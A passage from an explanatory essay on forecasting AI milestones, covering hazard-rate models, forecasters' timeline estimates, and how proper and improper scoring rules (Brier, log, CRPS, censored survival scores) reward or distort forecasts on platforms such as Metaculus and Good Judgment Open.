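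A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, goes further and calls the model useless, because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could be sensibly estimated. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because they are just a convenient way to assign probabilities to different amounts of total effort required. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. Their yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades these models agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two, since a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that it could be just one. LEAP's 1.7%, 2.6%, 2.7% and 2.0% show a very slight version of the same rise and decline. The commenter is right that the number 1/300 has little support, and Davidson says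 much the same about his comparisons.

### Soon, or much later

Many people think current methods may well be enough for AGI, in which case it is close, and that otherwise it needs ideas nobody has had yet. A single hazard, known or unknown, doesn't fit this view. Suppose a forecaster gives each possibility a 50% chance, and puts the yearly chance of AGI arriving at 20% if current methods are enough and 1% if they aren't.

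| Years without AGI | Chance that current methods suffice | Chance of AGI in the next year | Original F for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% | 36% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% | 49% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.3% | 59% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 1.0% | 70% |

The overall hazard falls by nine-tenths although neither of its two components changes. Each year without the milestone makes it less likely that current methods suffice, so the forecaster gives more weight to the slower rate. F passes 10% in the first year and 50% in the eleventh, but takes 160 years to reach 90%. If the slower rate were zero instead of 1%, F would never reach 50%, and there would be a 50% chance that the milestone never happens.

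A forecaster can therefore have a clear view of the technology and still give a very wide range. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also give very wide ranges. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave dates for an Automated Coder. The last two columns show the average yearly chances implied by those dates.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Yearly chance between the 10% and 50% dates | Yearly chance between the 50% and 90% dates |
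|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

Their median dates span just over two years, but their 90% dates span forty years. Kokotajlo's forecast is close to a 50% chance each year that the Automated Coder arrives, if it hasn't already. In Lifland's forecast, that chance drops by about four-fifths after his median date, so he expects a long wait if there is still no Automated Coder in 2030.

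Halstead's tail comes partly from his distrust of the group's own model. The model gave him 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because problems with AI's alignment and reasoning might hold coding back. His adjusted hazard averages 13% a year from 2030 to 2034 and 4.5% a year from 2035 to 2049. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes and limitations. Such adjustments are another form of mixture, in which the milestone comes soon if the model is right and much later if it isn't.

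The tails of these forecasts almost entirely reflect uncertainty about timing. All three forecasters give an Automated Coder at least a 90% chance of arriving, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government slowdowns. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built" and that the year is highly uncertain. Newspapers had reported the AI 2027 scenario as a confident prediction for that year.

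The August dates are outdated. In November the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. That system would have to do all of a leading project's coding as well as direct its research, so Halstead and Lifland can no longer hold medians of 2029 and 2030 for the coding alone.

### A lottery or a rising trend

A serious objection to this approach is that AI research is cumulative. Laboratories keep improving their systems until the systems are good enough, so the chance of success isn't the same every year. On this view, a forecaster should measure the trend, estimate the threshold and work out when the trend will reach it.

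The AI Futures Project's simplest model uses three numbers to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. "Coding uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. If all three numbers were exactly right, the hazard would be zero until that month and 100% in it.

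None of them is known exactly. Anthropic employees' self-reports, adjusted for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of eight months would put it in June 2029. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to each of these three doubling times and to the trend stalling before it reaches 20.

| Year | Possibilities still open at the start | Arrives this year if the doubling time is | Hazard |
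|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 3.5 months | 25% |
| 2028 | 3 | 5 months | 33% |
| 2029 | 2 | 8 months | 50% |
| 2030 and after | 1 | never | 0% |

Uncertainty about the trend and the threshold has produced a hazard, and the product formula gives 75% by the end of 2029, as it should. A hazard can describe a completely determined process that the forecaster is uncertain about, because its definition doesn't require the process itself to be random.

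This answers the objection to hazards in general, but not the objection to constant ones. In the trend model, the hazard rises as the trend nears the threshold and falls sharply once the plausible dates have passed. A forecaster who has a trend in mind but reports a constant 2% a year leaves out most of what they believe.

Trends also provide evidence before the milestone arrives, unlike a model that treats each year as a lottery. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive modelled forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold in November. When METR's study implied a speed-up of that size, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's trajectories that matched it, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Adding a second estimate, of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moved the dates later because it implied that progress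 in the model had been accelerating less steeply. A simple extrapolation of research skill gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much faster employees say they work gave mid-2028.

Those dates are more than a year apart even though the methods start from much the same facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the date an exponential trend gives. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and without a slowdown he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also wants plans to include a fallback in case one takes longer to arrive.

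The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average narrow its forecast for an Automated Coder, but that the range might widen if the milestone began to look further off. Computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so any shortfall in progress would take longer to make up. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also expected such slowdowns, before counting any help from AI in its own development. A forecaster who agrees should let the hazard rise while these inputs are growing fast and fall afterwards, and should state the years in which it would start to fall.

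## Scoring a yes-or-no question that has a deadline

A forecaster with a chance for each year can work out a probability for any deadline, and so can answer any dated binary question about the milestone. Once the question settles, a scoring rule turns that answer into a number. For AGI by the end of 2030, Ada's 5% and Ben's 24% would earn these scores:

| Forecast | Brier score if AGI arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if AGI arrives | Log score if it doesn't |
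|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| Ben: 24% | 0.5776 | 0.0576 | −1.43 | −0.27 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and a score closer to zero is better.

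An average Brier score is hard to interpret because its units are squared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* suggests taking the square root. It gives scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best language models at the time, which means the superforecasters were typically off by about 29 percentage points and the models by about 32.

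### Why both scores are proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of "yes" is p and reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Ada, who believes 5%, expects a score of 0.0475 if she reports 5% and 0.0836 if she copies Ben's 24%.

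The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is again p.

Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster would average 0.72 by reporting the true 17%, and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

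The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the answer is "yes" and lowers it by 2.3 if the answer is "no", while the Brier penalty for a "no" grows by only 0.018. The log score is also the only score consistent with conditional probability, according to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in the first year and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance in the second. If it arrives in neither, the two yearly log scores of ln 0.9 add up to ln 0.81, which is also the score for a single two-year forecast of 19%. The yearly Brier scores add up to 0.02, but the single forecast scores 0.036.

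### Averaging over the days a question was open

These proofs apply to a single report that is scored once. Forecasting platforms let people revise their reports while a question is open, and usually average the scores over time. This causes problems for "by date D" questions, because only a "yes" can settle one early, so how long it stays open depends on the answer.

Suppose a question covers two periods, and the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first and, if it hasn't happened, a 10% chance in the second. When the question opens, the true probability that the event happens by the deadline is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A forecaster reports q for the first period and, if the question is still open, r for the second. The platform averages the Brier scores over the periods in which the question was open.

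| What happens | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the first period | 0.10 | (1 − q)² |
| Event in the second period | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½(1 − q)² + ½(1 − r)² |
| No event | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | ½q² + ½r² |

Multiply each score by its probability and collect the terms that contain q:

0.10(1 − q)² + 0.045(1 − q)² + 0.405q² = 0.145(1 − q)² + 0.405q².

The slope of this expression is −0.29(1 − q) + 0.81q, which is zero when 1.10q = 0.29, so the best opening report is 26.4%, not 19%. The same steps for r give 0.045(1 − r)² + 0.405r², which is lowest when r is 10%, the honest report.

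The distortion comes from the first row of the table. If the event happens at once, the opening report makes up the whole average, but in the other two cases it makes up only half. The platform therefore gives the opening report extra weight when a high number looks good. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the same weights lead to the same 26.4%.

Exaggerating improves the forecaster's expected score only slightly here, from 0.150 to 0.147. The distortion grows with more periods. The next table covers ten periods with a 10% chance in each.

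| At the start of period | True probability of "yes" | Report with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 87% |
| 2 | 61% | 80% |
| 5 | 47% | 56% |
| 8 | 27% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

The event happens in period k with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1), in which case the opening report makes up 1/k of the average. Adding the products of these two numbers over the ten periods gives 0.235 for "yes". The corresponding figure for "no" is 0.9¹⁰/10, or 0.035. The best opening report is therefore 0.235/(0.235 + 0.035), or 87%.

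Taken at face value, such forecasts would mislead readers about both whether and when the event will happen. A fall from 87% to 80% after one quiet period implies that the event had a 37% chance of happening in that period, when its real chance was 10%. The forecaster would seem to think, like Ben, that the milestone will come very soon if it comes at all, while actually believing that the hazard is constant.

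### Fixing the weights in advance

Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging over the whole scheduled life of a question. If the question resolves early, the time between resolution and the scheduled close still counts in the average, with a score of zero. In the two-period example, the opening report therefore always has a weight of one half, so the terms containing q become ½[0.19(1 − q)² + 0.81q²], which is lowest at q = 19%.

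Any fixed number could replace the zero and the scoring rule would still be proper, because the forecaster's report can't affect that number. Zero is a perfect Brier score, but on Metaculus's Baseline score it is what a forecast of 50% earns.

Metaculus explains the rule with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" If it averaged scores only up to the landing, people could score well by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts as 2030 approached. A high early forecast would earn a large reward if astronauts landed soon, and if they didn't, years of low forecasts would dilute the penalty. Metaculus suggests treating each day as a separate question, whose weight the platform must decide beforehand.

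The rule can give low scores to people who were right. A steady forecast of 80% earns 68 Baseline points on a question that resolves "yes", but if the question was due to stay open for five years and the event happens after one, the average is about 14. Metaculus has long accepted this drawback. *New scoring system* (Metaculus, 2016) introduced time-averaging to reward early forecasts and mentioned that it also fixed a concern about early resolution. Until 2022, Metaculus gave a 50% bonus for a forecaster's last prediction, but only on questions that did not resolve early.

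Forecasts made at different times don't have to carry equal weight. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that late errors should carry a heavier penalty because forecasting usually gets easier as information arrives. They tested several strictly proper scores on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a geopolitical tournament, and preferred one whose weights rise steadily over time. For a "by date D" question, a platform would have to base those weights on the scheduled deadline, not the day the question settles. Heavier late weights are also a doubtful fit for AI milestones, since governments and companies mostly want the forecasts for early warning.

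With fixed weights, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities only if they keep their forecasts up to date. Someone who forecasts once and never updates, as in most published AI forecasts, has to choose one number for every period, including later ones in which less time remains. The best single number is 15% in the two-period example and 46% in the ten-period one, below the opening probabilities of 19% and 65%. A grader can avoid this problem by scoring the opening forecast once, against the final outcome. Metaculus's "spot" scores are similar, using only the forecast standing at a specified time.

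### Good Judgment Open and related platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that several well-known forecasting sites used an improper scoring rule. Two of them, Good Judgment Open and Georgetown University's CSET-Foretell, ran on Cultivate Labs software and averaged Brier scores only up to the day of resolution.

The proof uses an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0% after that. The expected score is

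0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

It is lowest at q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%. The forecaster does best by reporting more than seven times the true probability.

The error grows as the risky period gets shorter. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards. Sempere and Lawsen's formula gives a best report of about 88%, though they print 99.86% because of an arithmetic slip. They are right that the best report has no ceiling below 100%. They note that a question about nuclear war, opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have suffered from this error just when an accurate probability mattered most.

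The effect is smaller for less extreme questions. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance in the second, the best report is 75%. Reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150. Under a proper Brier score, the same exaggeration would worsen the expected score from 0.240 to 0.263.

A flawed score can affect forecasters even if they don't know about the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and they judged the early forecasts far too high. They doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. People may learn from the score's feedback, and those who happen to exaggerate rise in the rankings. This single example is weak evidence, though, because the crowd may have had reasons to expect an early departure.

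The flaw may also have affected research on superforecasters. Of the 22 studies that Schuler and colleagues list, 19 used a plain average of Brier scores over the days a question was open, starting from each person's first forecast. One well-known technique from that research is "extremizing", or pushing a crowd's forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen construct a case in which extremizing accurate probabilities improves the flawed score and worsens the proper one. They guess that the effect on the published results is small, and note that the superforecasters' lead over rival teams was much larger than the 10–20% they might have gained by exploiting the rule.

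Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, said it already knew about the problem. It had raised the problem during the US government tournament where the superforecasters became known, but other participants voted against correcting the rule. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters did use a proper scoring rule.

There is no public record of the other sites fixing this flaw. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, answered the critique by defending relative scores, which compare a forecaster with the crowd, but did not address early resolution. Comparing with the crowd doesn't remove the flaw, because no forecaster controls the crowd's score. CSET-Foretell became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. In September 2024, its *Frequently Asked Questions* still described Brier and relative Brier scores without mentioning any adjustment for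 questions that settle early, and its archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its public rule, so anyone using its records needs to know how it treats early resolution. The same applies to any track record with many "by date D" questions, including those on AI.

Sempere and Lawsen propose the same solution that Metaculus uses, but the two sources describe it in opposite terms. Metaculus calls its rule "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen advise platforms *not* to truncate the participation rate.

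Fixed weights can't remove every reason to exaggerate. CSET-Foretell asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. One of its top forecasters commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, whereas a "no" was probably five years away, by which time the points would no longer matter. Someone who thinks this way will report too high a probability under any rule that awards points when the question resolves. For "AGI by 2100?", few of today's forecasters will be alive when a "no" is scored.

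### One day late

Even a proper score has to treat every outcome after the deadline alike. If AGI arrived on 1 January 2031, a question with a deadline at the end of 2030 would settle as "no", as it would if AGI never arrived.

The records of the RAND Forecasting Initiative include an INFER question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public in 2023. It settled as "no", and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected the model in 2025 or thought OpenAI would never release it.

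An enthusiast gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of each of the next four years. A doubter gives it 2% by each of those dates. If AGI arrives on 1 January 2031, the enthusiast was right to expect it and nearly right about when, but gets a Brier score of 0.81 on the 2030 question. The doubter gets 0.0004, which is almost perfect.

| Average Brier score | Enthusiast, 2030 only | Doubter, 2030 only | Enthusiast, all five deadlines | Doubter, all five deadlines |
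|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives on 1 January 2031 | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| No AGI by the end of 2034 | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.88 | 0.0004 |

A date ladder reverses the ranking. The enthusiast is still penalized for the missed 2030 deadline, but the four later questions resolve as "yes". Each further year of delay would add another penalty, so the total reflects how late the milestone was. Like a single question, a ladder can't distinguish late from never beyond its last deadline, so AGI on 1 January 2035 would be scored the same as no AGI.

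The choice of deadlines also determines how much each part of a forecast counts in the total score. Adding 2060, 2080 and 2100 to these deadlines would give more weight to whether the milestone occurs.

### Five deadlines, one event

Adding up the scores from a ladder keeps the incentive to be honest. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that a sum of proper scores is proper, even if the questions are closely related. But a ladder of five deadlines for one milestone does not give five separate tests of the forecaster. It can settle in only six ways, compared with 32 for five unrelated yes-or-no questions, because a "yes" for one deadline forces a "yes" for all the later ones.

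If a milestone has probability F₁ of arriving by one deadline and F₂ by a later one, the correlation between the two outcomes is

√[F₁(1 − F₂) / (F₂(1 − F₁))].

If a milestone has a 20% chance of being reached by the earlier deadline and a 25% chance by the later one, the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.87. For estimating a forecaster's skill from an average score, those two questions provide about as much information as 1.07 independent ones.

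Ignoring this can badly mislead someone comparing Ada and Ben. Suppose the onlooker trusts them equally at first, and AGI arrives on 1 January 2031. Ada had put 15% on arrival between 2031 and 2035, and Ben 12%. The onlooker should therefore move to 56% in favour of Ada's view. An onlooker who instead treated the deadlines of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100 as five independent questions would multiply together how much better or worse Ada did than Ben on each:

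(0.95/0.76) × (0.20/0.36) × (0.40/0.40) × (0.80/0.40) × (1.00/0.40) = 3.5.

That would give Ada 78%. Most of the excess comes from the last two deadlines, whose outcomes were already known once AGI arrived in 2031.

Scoring each deadline only if the milestone hasn't arrived by the previous one removes the double counting. Ada gave a 95% chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 and, if that held, a 15.8% chance (15/95) of AGI by the end of 2035. Ben gave 76% and 15.8% (12/76). Ada's log scores add up to ln 0.15 and Ben's to ln 0.12, the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to AGI arriving between 2031 and 2035. All of the evidence for Ada comes from AGI not arriving before 2031. Its later arrival favours neither forecaster because both gave it the same conditional probability.

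Tournament organisers face the same problem when they combine questions into a ranking. Metaculus usually gives less weight to a question that is highly correlated with others in the tournament, especially within a group of related questions. INFER's rolling questions need similar care. One asked whether Israel and Saudi Arabia would publicly acknowledge resuming talks on normalising relations "in the next six months", and INFER scored the forecasts one month at a time. Two consecutive six-month windows share five months, so one announcement can settle several windows, and someone who did well on a dozen of them may have been right about a single event.

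## Scoring a full distribution and forecasts that are still open

When Ada and Ben answered one deadline after another, their log scores added up to the logarithm of the probability each had given to the years in which AGI arrived. A grader who has a forecaster's whole curve can take that logarithm directly. The probability of any period before the horizon is p times the period's conditional probability, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

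ln P(period) = ln p + ln P(period | the milestone occurs by the horizon).

The log score is therefore exactly the sum of a score for whether the milestone occurs by the horizon, ln p, and a score for when it occurs. If the milestone doesn't occur by the horizon, the whole score is ln(1 − p), because there is no date to score.

### A mark for whether and a mark for when

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two new forecasters, A and B, each divide their probability for a milestone among four outcomes. Each score below is the mark for whether plus the mark for when. Every number is rounded separately, so the two marks may not add up exactly to the score.

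| Outcome | A's probability | A's score | B's probability | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 30% | −0.80 − 0.41 = −1.20 | 5% | −0.05 − 2.94 = −3.00 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 10% | −0.80 − 1.50 = −2.30 | 20% | −0.05 − 1.56 = −1.61 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 5% | −0.80 − 2.20 = −3.00 | 70% | −0.05 − 0.31 = −0.36 |
| Not by 2040 | 55% | −0.60 | 5% | −3.00 |

If the milestone arrives in 2029, B scores −1.61 and A scores −2.30. B scores higher only because B gave a 95% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2040, while A gave 45%. A did very slightly better on timing, with 22% of p on the three years that include 2029, compared with B's 21%. Someone who saw only the totals would think B had predicted the date better. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2040, A scores −0.60 and B scores −3.00.

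The result for 2029 also depends on the length of the periods the grader scores. Suppose the grader scores single years, B had spread the 20% evenly over the three years, and A had put the whole 10% on 2029. B's score falls to −2.71 while A's stays at −2.30, so A now wins. Shorter periods give more weight to precise timing without changing the score for whether the milestone happens, so the grader should set the periods before anyone forecasts.

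### Grading only the milestones that arrived

Retrospectives often compare forecasters' predicted dates only for milestones that AI has already reached, which gives forecasters who expect this a reason to claim that every milestone is certain. If the grader scores the probability given to the period in which a milestone arrives, and awards zero when it doesn't arrive, A expects a score of −0.74 from an honest report. A can raise that to −0.38 by scaling up the first three probabilities to 67%, 22% and 11%, and giving "not by 2040" a probability of zero.

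Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, address the general problem of scoring forecasts when the grader cares about only one region of the possible outcomes, such as large financial losses. Scoring only the conditional distribution inside the region keeps forecasters honest about its shape but ignores how much probability they gave the region as a whole. Holzmann and Klar add a proper yes-or-no score for that probability, which the grader applies whatever happens. The total score is then proper for both the region's probability and the distribution inside it.

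For a milestone, the region is every date up to the horizon. The theorem therefore covers LEAP's two-part question if p is scored in every case and the conditional dates are scored only when AGI arrives by the horizon. The two parts can use different rules, such as the Brier score for whether and the log score for when. The timing part will still matter less to doubters, because someone who gives the milestone a 5% chance expects a careless date to hurt their score only one time in twenty.

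Metaculus treats the end of a date question similarly. If the milestone arrives after the question's last date, the site scores the forecast as an answer to the yes-or-no question "Will the value be above the upper bound?" For a question that ends in 2040, it would use the probabilities that A and B gave to a later date, 55% and 5%.

For a date within the range, the Metaculus score is the logarithm of the probability density at the actual date. A density is probability per unit of time, so it can exceed 1 and the score can be positive. If the years 2027 to 2040 count as one unit, and A and B spread their probability evenly within each period, an arrival in 2029 gives A a score of −0.76 and B a score of −0.07. The difference of 0.69 is the same as before, and only such differences are meaningful. Metaculus also adds a density of 0.01 everywhere, so a forecaster who had ruled out the actual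 date gets about −4.6 instead of minus infinity.

### Credit for near misses

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 95% chance of arriving in 2034 and a 5% chance of arriving in 2035. Another gives it a 95% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 5% chance of arriving in 2035. If it arrives in 2035, both get a log score of −3.00, although the first forecaster's most likely year was off by one year and the second's by seven.

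*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) calls a score "local" if it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. For continuous quantities such as dates, the log score is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local. The paper favours local scores, partly because it may seem unreasonable for a score to depend on other features of the forecast.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does count them. For a milestone that arrives at time T,

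CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1(T ≤ t)]² dt,

where 1(T ≤ t) is 1 if the milestone has arrived by t and 0 if it hasn't. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will it arrive by t?" As *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) puts it, the CRPS is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds, which makes it a date ladder with infinitely many rungs. Lower is better.

With one deadline at the end of each year, the forecaster who favoured 2034 is badly wrong about one deadline and gets a total Brier score of 0.90, while the forecaster who favoured 2028 is equally wrong about seven and gets 6.32. Adding up yearly Brier scores suits AI milestones whose date is open to argument. If a laboratory announces a proof in December and others verify it in January, choosing between the two dates changes only one of the yearly Brier scores, but it could completely change a yearly log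 score.

### Why the CRPS needs a horizon

The CRPS doesn't work for forecasts that allow for "never". If F levels off at 80%, every later deadline adds 0.04 to the score once the milestone arrives, or 0.64 if it never does. These additions continue without end, so even a 1% chance of "never" makes the total infinite, and careful and careless forecasters get the same score. The standard theorem, as *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) states it, guarantees that the CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean, and any chance of "never" makes the mean infinite.

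Stopping the integral at a horizon solves this. Holzmann and Klar note that the CRPS remains proper if the grader gives different deadlines different weights, and a horizon gives every later deadline a weight of zero. But the choice of horizon can determine which forecaster scores better. The next table gives A's and B's total Brier scores over the fourteen year-end deadlines from 2027 to 2040, assuming each spread their probability evenly within each period.

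| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 2027 | 4.98 | 4.65 |
| Arrives in 2029 | 4.24 | 2.98 |
| Not by 2040 | 2.33 | 4.55 |

If the milestone arrives in 2027, B gets the better total, even though A gave that year 30% and B only 5%. A's doubt about whether the milestone would ever come adds to A's penalty at every deadline through the 2030s, long after the answer is known. With a horizon of 2035, A would have the better (lower) total, 3.41 to B's 4.42. The CRPS doesn't split cleanly as the log score does, because p affects the Brier score at every deadline.

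A grader who wants to give credit for near misses and still mark whether and when separately can use Holzmann and Klar's construction, which gives a Brier score for p and, if the milestone arrives, a CRPS for the conditional timing distribution. For an arrival in 2027, A gets 0.30 on whether and 0.26 on when, while B gets almost zero on whether and 4.41 on when. These marks describe the forecasts much better than 4.98 and 4.65. But the marks for whether and when are in different units, so anyone who adds them has to decide how much a year's error in timing should count relative to an error about whether the milestone arrives.

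### Scoring a forecast before it settles

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, nobody knows which of the two remaining outcomes will come true, so a grader can score only the probability of "not yet". That was 60% for A and 75% for B, which gives log scores of −0.51 and −0.29.

Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, treats such censored cases as routine. Statisticians score a forecast for a patient as follows:

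- if the event has happened, the logarithm of the probability (or density) given to its date;
- if it hasn't, ln(1 − F(c)), where c is the date of the last observation.

The score at the end of 2030 carries over into the final score. If the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2040, ln(5/60), or −2.48, is added to A's −0.51, and ln(70/75), or −0.07, is added to B's −0.29. The totals are −3.00 and −0.36, as in the first table. Later events can't raise a score based on probabilities, so A's final score can't be better than −0.51.

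B's lead of 0.22 at the end of 2030 could grow to 2.64 or turn into a deficit of 2.40. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should favour B by only 56% to 44% at that point.

The grader has to choose the scoring date without regard to progress toward the milestone. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of censoring, where observation ends before the event has occurred. The end of observation may be unrelated to the event, linked to it through known characteristics, or linked to it through something unrecorded that drives both. They reviewed 92 papers and found that about 72% used measures that did not fit the papers' stated aims, often without stating or correcting for an assumption about censoring.

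OpenAI's decision to stop scoring persuasion risk shows why this matters for AI. If the decision had nothing to do with how close its models were to a High score, a grader could fairly score every forecaster on the fact that no model had reached High by the day OpenAI stopped. But if the company dropped the category because a High score was near, this method would give too much credit to forecasters who had thought one unlikely. Outsiders can't tell from the missing scores which explanation is right. A grader can avoid the problem by announcing a scoring date in advance, provided that the measure is still in use then.

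### Charging for each quiet year

Someone who forecasts with yearly chances can receive a running score based on the hazard alone. Dawid and Musio give a whole family of such scores, one for each choice of a convex function. With the square as that function, and λ(u) as the hazard at time u, the penalty at time m is

∫₀ᵐ λ(u)² du, minus 2λ(m) if the milestone arrives at m.

The forecaster's penalty grows for as long as the milestone stays away, and it grows faster if they stated a higher hazard. The milestone's arrival reduces the penalty by an amount that depends on the hazard they had stated for that moment. After four years without the milestone, the penalty is 0.01 for a constant hazard of 5% a year and 0.04 for one of 10%. If the milestone then arrives, the penalties fall to −0.09 and −0.16, so the higher hazard scores better.

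Suppose the true hazard is λ₀. Until the milestone arrives, the expected penalty per unit of time is λ² − 2λλ₀, which equals (λ − λ₀)² − λ₀², so forecasters minimize it by honestly reporting λ = λ₀. Dawid and Musio state that the family is proper even when observation stops at a random time, as long as the stopping carries no information about the event. Choosing the function λ ln λ instead gives the censored log score with its sign reversed, apart from a constant on arrival.

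### Why the log score is easier to use than the Brier score

A grader might also want to use A's 45% and B's 95% for 2040 before the question resolves. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, Yanagisawa (2023) extended four well-known scores to censored data, such as forecasts on questions that are still open. The four include the log score, the Brier score and a version of the CRPS for fixed dates. He proved that each is proper if the grader knows certain weights.

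For a 2040 deadline that the grader scores at the end of 2030, the weight is the true probability that the milestone arrives by 2040, given that it hasn't arrived by 2030:

w = [F(2040) − F(2030)] / [1 − F(2030)].

The score is then w(1 − q)² + (1 − w)q², where q is the forecaster's probability for 2040. But w is what the forecasters disagree about. If the grader takes w from each person's own forecast, it is 8% for A and 93% for B. A then scores 0.21 and B scores 0.06, which is better only because B is more certain.

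Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tested this shortcut in simulations where they knew the true distribution. In one of four settings, they compared the true distribution with four forecasts designed to exploit the flaw, and the Brier scores with borrowed weights ranked the true distribution last. Scores whose adjustment didn't depend on the forecast ranked it first in all four settings.

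Yanagisawa concludes that only one of his extensions, a simplified log score, is usable for evaluation. It needs no weights because it sets them to zero. This is accurate when the periods are short, and his experiments suggest using more than sixteen of them. A's and B's periods are wide, so a grader scoring their forecasts in the middle of 2029 would have to guess how much of the probability for 2028 to 2030 fell before then. Scoring at the end of a period removes the guess and makes the simplified score exact.

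One version of the CRPS for survival data gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. It counts the Brier scores only for deadlines up to the present while a case is still open, but for all deadlines, past and future, once the event has happened. If the grader scores at the end of 2030, deadlines from 2031 onwards count only if the milestone has already arrived, in which case the answer to each is "yes". The best report for 2031 is therefore 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Jonkers and colleagues fix this by stopping at the same date in both cases, and platforms that average scores over time need a similar rule.

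### When censored scores stop being proper

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, examined the log and Brier scores that medical researchers commonly use. Both are strictly proper if every patient eventually has the event, but they can lose this property if some patients have neither the event nor a recorded end to their observation. Those patients contribute nothing to the expected score, so it leaves out the cases that would have rewarded a high probability of "never".

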